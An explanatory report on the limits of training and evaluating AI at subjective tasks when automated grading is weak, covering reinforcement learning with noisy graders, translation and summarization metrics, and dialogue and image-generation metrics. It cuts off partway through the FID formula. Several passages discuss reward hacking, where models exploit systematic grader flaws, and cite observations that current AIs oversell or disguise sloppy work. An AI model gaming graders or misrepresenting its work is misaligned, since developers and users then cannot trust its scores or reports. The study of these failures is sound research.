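# Limits on improving AI at subjective tasks when automated grading is weak

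## Why training depends on grading, and when a grader is weak

Developers improve an AI system largely by scoring what it produces and adjusting it towards whatever scored well. This works best when a program can do the scoring, as with arithmetic, competition mathematics or code that has to pass a set of tests. Much of what people want from AI has no such test. Competent people disagree about what makes good prose, advice or design, and about which research projects deserve attention. By 2002, machine translation researchers were already using automatic metrics to work around this problem. The problem has become more pressing as AI systems take over parts of AI research, because a system that can run experiments unattended still needs a way to tell whether the resulting model writes better stories.

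A grader is anything that scores an output, such as a program, a formula, a person or another model. It is weak when its scores are noisy, biased, or slow or expensive to produce, compared with the judgment people care about.

Suppose a language model is asked to add 347 and 586, and then to write a thousand-word story about two sisters clearing out their late mother's house. A developer who wants to improve the model at either task will probably use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and software adjusts it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one step of a common version into four parts. First, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Second, a grader scores each answer. Third, the software subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the spread, so each answer is rated only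 relative to the others in its group. Fourth, the software adjusts the model to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less so.

Suppose the model tries the sum eight times and gets 933 twice. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the step changes nothing, which is why Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training cannot create an ability the model did not already show. When a program does the checking, as here, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Even these checkers make mistakes. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies,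 cites an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers in rewritten form.

The story goes through the same four steps, and only the scoring is hard. Somebody or something has to put a number on eight stories, consistently enough that the differences between the numbers mean something. (Only the differences matter. A grader that overrates all eight equally does no harm, because the subtraction removes the excess.)

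### Three uses of a grader

In the loop just described, the grader supplies the rewards, and training requires a large number of them. A modest run might have 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight stories per prompt, for a total of 512,000 stories. At five minutes a story, human readers would need about 43,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work, to grade them. A program could grade the answers to as many sums almost instantly. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build a reinforcement learning environment.

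Developers also use graders to measure whether a change to the model helped, which takes far fewer verdicts than training. Reading five hundred stories from the old model and five hundred from the new one would take about 83 hours, so a human panel can do this even when using it as a reward would be impractical. Weak automatic measures can be useful too. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes how his colleagues track whether models behave as intended. One AI agent tries to provoke the model into misbehaving, and a separate model judges the transcript. He calls the resulting metric very imperfect but the best available, and says it is useful for telling which fixes worked.

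Finally, a model can grade its own output while it works. A coding agent writes a function, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) links the rapid progress of such agents to this cycle of generating and verifying, which software can repeat until the result is good enough. The simplest version is best-of-n selection, in which the model produces n outputs and the one with the top score is kept. The model doesn't change, so all the improvement comes from the selection. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham sketches why the grader limits what this can achieve. He models a person with many ideas of unknown value who must spend effort to find out what each is worth. The easier it is to inspect ideas, the more an extra one is worth, so a hundred drafts of the sisters' story are worth hardly more than one if nobody can rank them.

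### What makes a task hard to grade

Leike (2024) proposed a spectrum of research tasks from crisp to fuzzy, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) restates it. A crisp task, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. The distinction is useful, but "fuzzy" covers several problems that need different solutions.

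Adding judges can resolve disagreements caused by mistakes, but not those caused by taste. If two editors differ because one of them skimmed, a bigger panel solves the problem, since independent mistakes average out. If they differ because one likes plain prose and the other ornate, a bigger panel only gives a more stable average of tastes, and a model trained on it will learn to write for an average reader who resembles neither editor. Extra judges also add little when they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges amounted to about two independent votes.

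A grader can also be weak because sound verdicts exist but are expensive. Cunningham's examples are judging the quality of an academic paper and checking whether code does what its specification asks. He classes judging whether a joke is funny or an image looks good as cheap, which seems right, at least for a human reader, who needs a few seconds. So a thoroughly subjective task can still be cheap to grade one output at a time, but grading half a million outputs is expensive. More money solves this problem as far as the budget allows.

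For some tasks, it takes a long time to find out how good the work was. The standard example is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives a common version of the argument, which is that even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter, and only time and real-world impact can. Spending more on grading mostly doesn't help in such cases, but waiting does. A developer can keep this year's strategy memos and grade them once it's clear whether their predictions came true, though by then the grades will apply to an old model's work.

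A developer can train a grader even when nobody can state the criteria, as long as people can apply them reliably. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of recognizing a bus in a picture, which people do without being able to say exactly how. If the developer can pay for enough of these judgments, it can train a grader to imitate them.

The more serious problem is that judges are sometimes systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks with this problem "hard to supervise". Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and polling more of them would have measured their opinion more precisely without correcting the error. Experiments eventually contradicted the theory, but Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in fields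 such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence.

They count writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise because they think people can provide a reliable training signal for it. This is plausible for a clear business letter and more doubtful for a novel. There is little evidence on hard fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that his group spent a good part of 2025 on them without much progress and does not really know why. The group's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels do not benefit from reasoning, which would leave its methods with nothing to improve. If so, the lack of progress reflects the available test cases as much as the methods.

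### A worked example

Suppose a model answers some kind of question well 30% of the time, and a grader accepts 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 answers, the grader accepts 27 of the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones. Of the 41 accepted answers, 27, or 66%, are good.

Best-of-n selection with this grader keeps any answer that passes, or a random one if none does. The kept answer is good 30% of the time with one draw, 58% with four, and just under 66% with ten. More draws leave it at about 66%, because only that share of the answers the grader accepts are good. A perfect grader would have reached 97% with ten draws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar ceiling in earlier work on code generation, where wrong programs that passed their tests limited the gains from resampling, however much compute was used.

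Training can get past the ceiling because it raises the share of the model's answers that are good, which started at 30%. In the simplest case, each round of training makes the model's answers match the mix in the accepted pile, so 66% are good after one round. If the grader's error rates stay the same, the share rises to 90% after the second round and 98% after the third. Each round multiplies the ratio of good answers to bad by 4.5, because the grader accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. In this case, the grader's mistakes only add two or three rounds of training.

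Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more realistic account of the update. In their model, the direction of learning depends on the share of good answers accepted minus the share of bad answers accepted, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. While this difference is positive, bad answers eventually disappear, and noise mainly slows this down. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. When the grader is used to measure progress, the same 0.7 makes a real improvement of ten percentage points show up as seven. A developer then needs roughly twice as many samples to be as sure of the improvement as with a perfect grader.

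So far, the grader's mistakes on bad answers have been random. Now suppose one answer in a hundred is long, confident, well formatted and wrong. The grader accepts 95% of these showy answers and treats all others as before.

| Rounds of training | Good answers | Showy bad answers | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.0% | 41.8% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 2.3% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
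| 20 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 90.4% |
| 63 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 94.4% |

For the first five rounds, training works, and the ordinary bad answers disappear. That leaves good answers, which pass 90% of the time, and showy ones, which pass 95% of the time, so each round slightly increases the share of showy answers. The acceptance rate keeps rising as the good answers vanish, and a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. Researchers later measured this pattern, known as overoptimization, in graders trained on human comparisons.

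The drift is slow here because showy answers have only a small advantage, which grows if the grader rejects more good answers. If it accepted only 60% of good answers, which seems a more likely figure for short stories than 90%, the showy ones would overtake them after eight rounds instead of 63. Selecting the top-graded output from a batch is also risky if the grader gives marks instead of a pass or fail, and gives showy answers the highest marks. Drawing more outputs then makes a bad choice more likely, because a batch of ten contains a showy answer about 10% of the time and a batch of a hundred contains one 63% of the time.

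### Random and systematic error

Experiments support the main distinction in this toy example. Gupta and Joshi call a grader's error random if, among equally correct answers, it is unrelated to both the question and the answer. They call it systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model in training can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

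Models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong at random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. At 50%, where the reward carries no information, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed only 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning. In other set-ups with a fixed training budget, random error both slowed learning and lowered the final result. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from entirely random rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the explanation, which may be that the model had already seen the test problems. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models doing mathematics,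 so the exact thresholds are less reliable than the general pattern.

Systematic errors behave differently. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the grader for simple arithmetic tasks; Gupta and Joshi give the figures. When the grader wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. When it rewarded the opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because correct answers earned more reward. The harm depended on how much extra reward a trigger earned, multiplied by how often the model already produced it. Such flaws can also occur without being planted. One model was trained against a judge that tended to reward the opening phrases of an argument, and it ended up giving "Thought Process:" as 94.26% of its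 outputs.

This is a problem for subjective tasks because the grader is usually a person or a model, and both respond to the surface of a text. Cunningham models the signal a reader receives as quality plus polish. That signal was good while polish took effort and tended to accompany quality, but language models have made polish easy to produce. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work and often seem to make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Training with a grader that rewards appearances would produce that behaviour, though these observations alone do not establish the cause.

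A grader's overall error rate gives little warning of any of this. In the worked example, an audit before training would have found that the grader accepted 21% of bad answers instead of 20%.

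## Machine translation and summarization: metrics that fell behind the systems, 2002 to 2026

Machine translation researchers have worked with a weak grader for longer than almost anyone else in AI. A sentence can have too many acceptable translations for an answer key to list, and people judge too slowly to check every change to a system. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, a formula that scores a translation by how much of its wording also appears in professional translations. BLEU remained the standard measure for most of the next two decades, while the systems changed almost completely.

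### How BLEU works

Suppose the reference, a professional's translation, is "the talks will not resume before the end of the month because the minister is ill". One system produces the same sentence without the word "not", which reverses the meaning. Another writes "as the minister is unwell negotiations will not restart until the end of the month", which is a good translation despite its different wording.

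BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference, a limit called clipping. Without clipping, an output of "the" repeated fifteen times would get full marks for single words. The reference contains "the" only four times, so clipping reduces the score to 4/15.

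The program then multiplies the four shares together and takes the fourth root, which gives their geometric mean. One low share pulls this mean down sharply, and the result is zero if no run of four words matches.

With these steps alone, a system could score well by writing very little. The output "the end of the month", for example, would get a perfect score because the whole phrase appears in the reference. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty. When an output of c words is shorter than its reference of r words, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). This factor is 0.11 for the five-word output. The near-copy and the paraphrase each have 15 words against the reference's 16, so each loses only about 6%.

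| | Near-copy (wrong) | Paraphrase (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Two-word runs | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Three-word runs | 11 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Four-word runs | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| BLEU | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The wrong translation scores more than twice as high as the right one. Dropping "not" lowers the score about as much as dropping any other word from the middle of the sentence, and the paraphrase gets no credit for "negotiations" or "restart".

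A single sentence with one reference is a hard test for BLEU. Papineni and his colleagues designed it to add up matches over a whole test set, where some of these accidents cancel out, and to use several references, one of which might well contain "negotiations". Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that researchers still very commonly scored single sentences against a single reference.

### What cheap scoring made possible

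BLEU was crude but useful. A developer could change a system, retranslate the test set and have a score almost at once. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments*, a 2016 thesis, lists the benefits: quick feedback on which features help, easy comparisons between research groups, and a score that software can optimize directly. Papineni and his colleagues had also shown that BLEU ranked five Chinese-to-English systems in the same order as human judges did.

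From 2003, researchers also used BLEU in training. Statistical systems chose among candidate translations by combining several scores, such as one for how often a phrase had been translated a certain way and one for how natural the English sounded. Franz Och's method, minimum error rate training, searched for the weights on these scores that gave the highest BLEU. The scores themselves came from counting words and phrases in existing human text, so the optimizer could adjust only these few weights. This probably limited how much it could exploit BLEU's flaws.

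Researchers also kept checking BLEU against human judgments. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports a shared task in which 14 teams translated between English and three other languages. The organizers computed automatic scores and had people rate fluency (whether the translation reads well) and adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning). The event became annual and is now called the Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT. Researchers later drew much of their evidence against the metrics from its human ratings.

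### Higher scores without better translations

The same year, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Part of their argument was that BLEU constrains word order only through matching n-grams. One can cut a translation between any two neighbouring words that don't match the reference as a pair, then reorder the pieces without lowering the score. Their example has 18 tokens and 10 matching pairs, which leaves eight pieces and 8! = 40,320 possible orders. For some sentences from a leading system of 2005, the number of orders exceeded 10^73.

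In a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the American standards institute, human judges ranked one Arabic-to-English entry first out of seven, but BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had produced this entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic statistical systems with the same training data, and most of these systems had been tuned with BLEU. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in the judges' adequacy scores across all seven entries, compared with 87% when the human-assisted entry was excluded.

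Seven entries are very few, but a second test gave a similar result. Callison-Burch and colleagues took Systran, a system based on hand-written rules, and trained a statistical system on so little data that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated both systems' translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that Systran's BLEU score greatly understated its quality. So BLEU could rank systems of the same design but failed when the designs differed. This is a serious limitation when researchers are choosing which approach to pursue, since a promising method could score poorly just because its translations used different words.

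The critique had little effect on practice. Researchers proposed alternatives, such as METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms, but the 2016 thesis still describes BLEU as by far the most widely used metric. That year Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google used reinforcement learning to optimize a neural translation system directly for BLEU. The score rose, but human raters saw no corresponding improvement.

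The same system was nonetheless a large advance over its statistical predecessors. It was trained mainly to predict each next word of a human translation, over a huge number of sentence pairs. This training needs no grader, because the human translation supplies the right answer at every step. Most of the progress in translation during the many years when BLEU was the standard metric came from this method, combined with better network designs and more text. BLEU was good enough to show that large changes had worked, and human evaluations confirmed it.

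Metrics were less reliable for judging small changes. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that the usual way of validating metrics gave researchers false confidence. Researchers computed the correlation between a metric's scores and human scores over all the systems in a competition, and one very bad system could dominate the result. Suppose four good systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and metric scores of 32, 30, 33 and 31. The correlation is exactly zero, so the metric is useless for choosing among them. Add a terrible system with a human score of 50 and a metric score of 15, and the correlation rises to 0.98, even though the metric can only identify the terrible system, which researchers could do without it.

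A developer therefore has to decide how large a gain in the metric to trust. A low threshold leads the developer to adopt changes that people cannot distinguish from no change, and a high one leads the developer to discard real improvements. Mathur and colleagues developed a way to measure both kinds of mistake against human judgments, so that researchers could at least see the trade-off.

### The human-parity dispute

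By then the human judgments had problems too. In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. They based the claim on human ratings rather than BLEU. Bilingual crowd workers scored each translation against its Chinese source, and the scores for the system and for a professional translation did not differ significantly.

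Two groups re-examined the claim within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare the human and machine translations. The translators had no clear preference about which kept the meaning better when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. This makes sense because translators who see only one sentence can't tell that a system has spelled someone's name in two different ways, or written "he" about a woman introduced a paragraph earlier.

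Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing. On sentences originally in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines three weaknesses of the original study: the raters, the missing context and the quality of the reference translations. It concludes that the finding of parity resulted from the evaluation design. The crowdsourcing method had been validated on older, worse systems and might not work when the remaining errors were subtle.

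*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) tested a more demanding alternative, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, on leading WMT systems in two language pairs. In MQM, professional translators read the text in context, mark every error, and label its type and severity. A formula then converts the marks into a score, usually by deducting five points for a major error and one for a minor error. With those weights, the near-copy in the earlier example would lose five points for the missing "not" and the paraphrase would lose none.

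The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the ranking by WMT's crowd workers. The professionals also clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones. Some automatic metrics even agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Researchers had often treated crowd ratings as correct when testing metrics, so some of the metrics' apparent errors may have been errors by the crowd.

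### Metrics that learn from human ratings

The metrics that did well in this comparison were of a new kind. The best known is COMET, which Ricardo Rei and colleagues at the translation company Unbabel published in 2020. COMET uses a language model trained on text in many languages to turn the source sentence, the translation and the reference each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures much of a sentence's meaning. A small network trained on past human ratings then compares the three embeddings and predicts the score a human rater would give. "Negotiations" and "talks" have similar embeddings, so the paraphrase no longer loses much for its choice of words. Later versions such as CometKiwi compare the translation directly with the source, without a reference.

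A clearly better automatic metric came into wide use only about fifteen years after the NIST evaluation of 2005. This became possible because general-purpose language models let metrics recognize paraphrases, and years of WMT campaigns had produced human ratings to train them on.

A better metric is also more tempting to optimize. One method is reranking, in which a system writes many translations and keeps the one that a reference-free metric scores highest. Another is minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the system writes, say, 100 translations of a sentence and a metric scores each one using the other 99 as references. The system keeps the translation with the highest average score, which is the one most like the rest. Both methods are forms of best-of-n selection, and they often improve translations. But if the same metric then grades the result, the errors that helped a translation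 get selected also raise its final score.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, WMT's organizers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) published an automatic ranking of that year's entries and cautioned that it might favour systems that rerank their outputs. The final results, published after human evaluation in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), support this caution. The automatic ranking combined three scores from learned metrics, including a version of COMET called XCOMET, with two from language models given a prompt called GEMBA. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people later evaluated. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, using a larger version of XCOMET as one reward and GEMBA with a different language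 model as another.

Human raters often disagreed with the automatic ranking. The table covers six of the languages that systems translated English into. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score in all six. The ranks include the human translation, and a range means the ratings could not separate the systems within it.

| Target language | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank with human raters | Its human score (0–100) | Best machine score |
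|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The most striking result is for Egyptian Arabic, where the four systems with the best automatic scores all got less than 4 points out of 100 from human raters, while GPT-4.1, which ranked much lower on automatic scores, got 77. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian. A metric that uses only the source and the translation usually has no information about which variety the user wanted, so it can give a high score to a fluent translation into the wrong one. Training can amplify this kind of systematic error.

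Human raters still placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first for ten language pairs in its own category, openly available models of at most 20 billion parameters. The overall ranking also included far larger commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. So training on learned metrics seems to have produced a good system that the same kind of metric then overrated. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the choice of rewards may explain the discrepancy, and a single competition entry can't show whether it does.

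In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) trained a translation model using a learned quality metric as a proxy for human preferences. Human evaluators confirmed that the translations improved.

### Human evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Human evaluation is still the final check for translation, and it is feasible because WMT runs it once a year. The timing data in the 2025 findings imply roughly 2,100 hours of work for 14 language pairs, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

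The raters in 2025 marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. On passages that several people rated, the correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. Averaging hundreds of ratings still separates systems that differ clearly, but it helps less with systems that are close together.

Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included them. This undermines any metric that relies on a reference, because a translation that is better than the reference loses marks for departing from it. The result should be read with some caution because WMT's translators do not polish their work as a publisher would, and the raters may have had stylistic preferences.

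The result for fiction matters more for subjective tasks in general. Literary texts received the highest scores of any domain, with the best system reaching 98.3 in Chinese, although the organizers had expected literary texts to be hard. This may be because the organizers had too few stories to select difficult ones. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that raters looking for errors may give high marks to a translation with no mistakes even if it loses the author's voice. Error marking makes translation easier to grade by focusing on the parts competent readers tend to agree on.

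For 2026 the organizers reduced the role of automatic metrics. In previous years there were too many entries for people to read, so a metric-based ranking decided which systems human raters saw, and a good system with poor automatic scores could be excluded. According to WMT, people now evaluate every entry, and weaker systems receive fewer ratings as the evaluation goes on, which limits the cost. Raters also see several translations of the same text together, a method that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. References have also lost their special status, as WMT (2026) tells metric developers that any they get will be machine translations corrected by people or selected by software.

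### Summarization

Summarization relied on ROUGE, a metric similar to BLEU that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. Its main versions measure how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the system's summary. BLEU divides the number of matches by the length of the output, whereas basic ROUGE divides it by the length of the reference, because the worst fault in a summary is often an omission. If the sentence about the minister were a reference summary, the version without "not" would contain 15 of its 16 words and 13 of its 15 word pairs, for ROUGE scores of 94% and 87%. The accurate paraphrase would get 63% and 47%. Another version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

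For years the leading summarizers were models trained on large collections of news articles with matching summaries. They learned to imitate the style of those summaries, which raised their ROUGE scores. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared them with GPT-3, which was given only a description of the task. GPT-3's summaries had lower ROUGE scores, but people overwhelmingly preferred them. They also avoided faults that the specialized models had picked up from their training data, such as factual errors.

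Reference-free metrics compare the summary with the article itself, for example by checking whether the article supports each claim. Goyal and colleagues found that neither these nor reference-based metrics could reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries. Researchers had validated most such metrics on the output of older systems, whose mistakes were different and probably easier to spot.

ROUGE had been the standard for 18 years by then, though asking readers directly had already exposed its failure, as when OpenAI trained summarizers on human comparisons in 2020. Systems improved beyond what ROUGE could measure because they were trained on vast amounts of general text and then on examples and ratings of how to follow instructions. This did not require a better formula for scoring summaries. Goyal and colleagues revealed GPT-3's advantage with about a thousand human preference judgments rather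 than a new formula, and they released the judgments for others to use.

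## Dialogue and image generation: progress without a reliable metric, 2014 to 2026

Researchers who began building neural chatbots and image generators around 2014 had an even harder grading problem than translation researchers. Two good translations of a sentence usually share many words because both have to keep its meaning, but two good replies to the same remark may share none, and two good pictures of a bedroom may look nothing alike. The automatic metrics for chatbots and image generators were often poor guides to quality, yet both kinds of system improved enormously.

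### Word overlap in conversation

Early chatbot researchers borrowed the word-overlap metrics BLEU and ROUGE. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how these metrics can fail. One speaker suggests going to see a movie, and the other answers, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model's reply to the same suggestion, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is reasonable but gets a BLEU score of zero.

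To find out how common such failures were, they took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, where people help each other with technical problems. Each conversation had five possible replies: one picked at random, three from different systems and one written by a person. Volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the 100 replies from each source matched the volunteers', where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

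| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With only 100 replies, a correlation below about 0.2 could easily be chance, so no metric showed any reliable relationship with the Ubuntu ratings. The volunteers agreed closely once their ratings were averaged, which means there was a shared standard for the metrics to miss. (The random replies probably made agreement easier.)

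The embedding metrics, which compare word meanings instead of exact words, were misleading in another way. They separated the better systems from the simpler ones with narrow margins of error, so a researcher who looked only at those margins would have thought they worked. Liu and colleagues suggested training a model on human ratings to do the grading, but said this might be as hard as generating good replies.

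### Meena and perplexity

Four years later, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, reported a much more encouraging result for Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. They used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of human text. If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and the best version of Meena reached 10.2. (Its "words" were often fragments of words.)

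For the human ratings, crowd workers decided whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the two percentages. The second question mattered because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sensibleness, higher than the chatbot DialoGPT's 62%, but zero for specificity.

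Across versions of Meena that differed in size, design and training time, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in free conversation. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72%. People scored 86%, and Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot that relied on hand-built rules, scored 56%. A filter and better settings for choosing replies raised Meena's score to 79%.

This contradicts the 2016 study less directly than it seems to. Liu and colleagues tested metrics on individual replies, whereas Adiwardana and colleagues compared averages over hundreds of replies, which removes much of the noise. The versions of Meena were also similar to one another, since they all had the same training data, and BLEU too had worked best among similar translation systems. Perplexity can't be computed for a chatbot like Mitsuku, which assigns no probabilities to words. Adiwardana and colleagues cautioned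 that the trend might not continue at lower perplexities.

### How predicting words improves replies

Meena was trained only to lower perplexity, which means getting better at predicting the next word. The same kind of training had already improved neural translation, and it doesn't require grading finished replies. If the reply to "I love tennis" begins "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger", a model will predict the next word better if it has learned something about tennis and uses the earlier message. A chatbot writes its replies by making the same kind of prediction one word at a time, so it can use what it learned in training.

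Scoring models on prediction also works better than BLEU when there are many good replies. Suppose 70% of people would decline the invitation to the movie and 30% would accept. A model that gives these two responses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average perplexity of 1.84. One that is 99% sure of a refusal has a worse perplexity of 4.0, because it gives acceptance a probability of only 0.01. A model therefore scores best by learning the whole range of human responses in the right proportions. BLEU compares one reply with one reference, so even a perfect model would get a low score whenever it accepted and the reference declined.

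Probability works well as a training target but is a weak way to grade finished replies. Meena normally drew 20 replies at random and kept the most probable, which worked well. Adiwardana and colleagues also tried beam search, which looks much harder for the most probable reply. With beam search, seven of the model's top ten replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" were variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The random draws included a reply about snorkeling, moving to Hawaii and studying marine biology. Any detailed reply is improbable because it could have contained so many other details, so searching hard for the most probable reply produces bland text.

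### The Inception Score

For several years the leading image generators lacked even this kind of measure. They were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator grades the generator's images during training, but its scores can't be used to compare GANs because it changes throughout. A GAN also doesn't assign a probability to each image, which rules out anything like perplexity. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Tim Salimans and colleagues wrote that the lack of a proper metric had held GANs back and proposed the Inception Score.

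The score uses Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of a dataset called ImageNet. For each generated image x, Inception gives a probability to every category y, written p(y|x). Averaging these over all the images gives p(y), the overall mix of categories. The score is

IS = exp( average over images of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. The score is high if Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many categories. A generator that produces only perfect dogs of one breed scores 1, the minimum. One that covers ten categories equally, with no doubt about any image, scores 10, and the maximum is 1,000.

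Nothing in the formula refers to real images. A generator could score 1,000 by storing one clear photograph per category and showing them in turn. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, found a worse problem. They took pictures from an ordinary GAN and repeatedly made small changes to the pixels to raise the probability Inception assigned to a chosen category. The results looked no more natural but scored about 900, while real photographs of the kind the GAN had learned to imitate score about 10.

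The score was also unreliable in ordinary use, when nobody was submitting such images. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 photographs with two versions of Inception that were almost equally accurate as classifiers, and one gave a score 11.5% higher than the other. They thought such differences could account for some claimed advances. They also noted that researchers used the score to decide when to stop training or which design to keep, which selects for errors in the score even if no one optimizes it directly.

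### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does compare generated images with real ones. Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) and presented it as more consistent than the Inception Score. A program passes real and generated images, usually 50,000 of each, through Inception. It takes 2,048 numbers from a late stage of the network, which describe the image's content, and summarizes each set of images by the averages of these features (μ) and a table of how they vary together (Σ). With r for real and g for generated, the distance is

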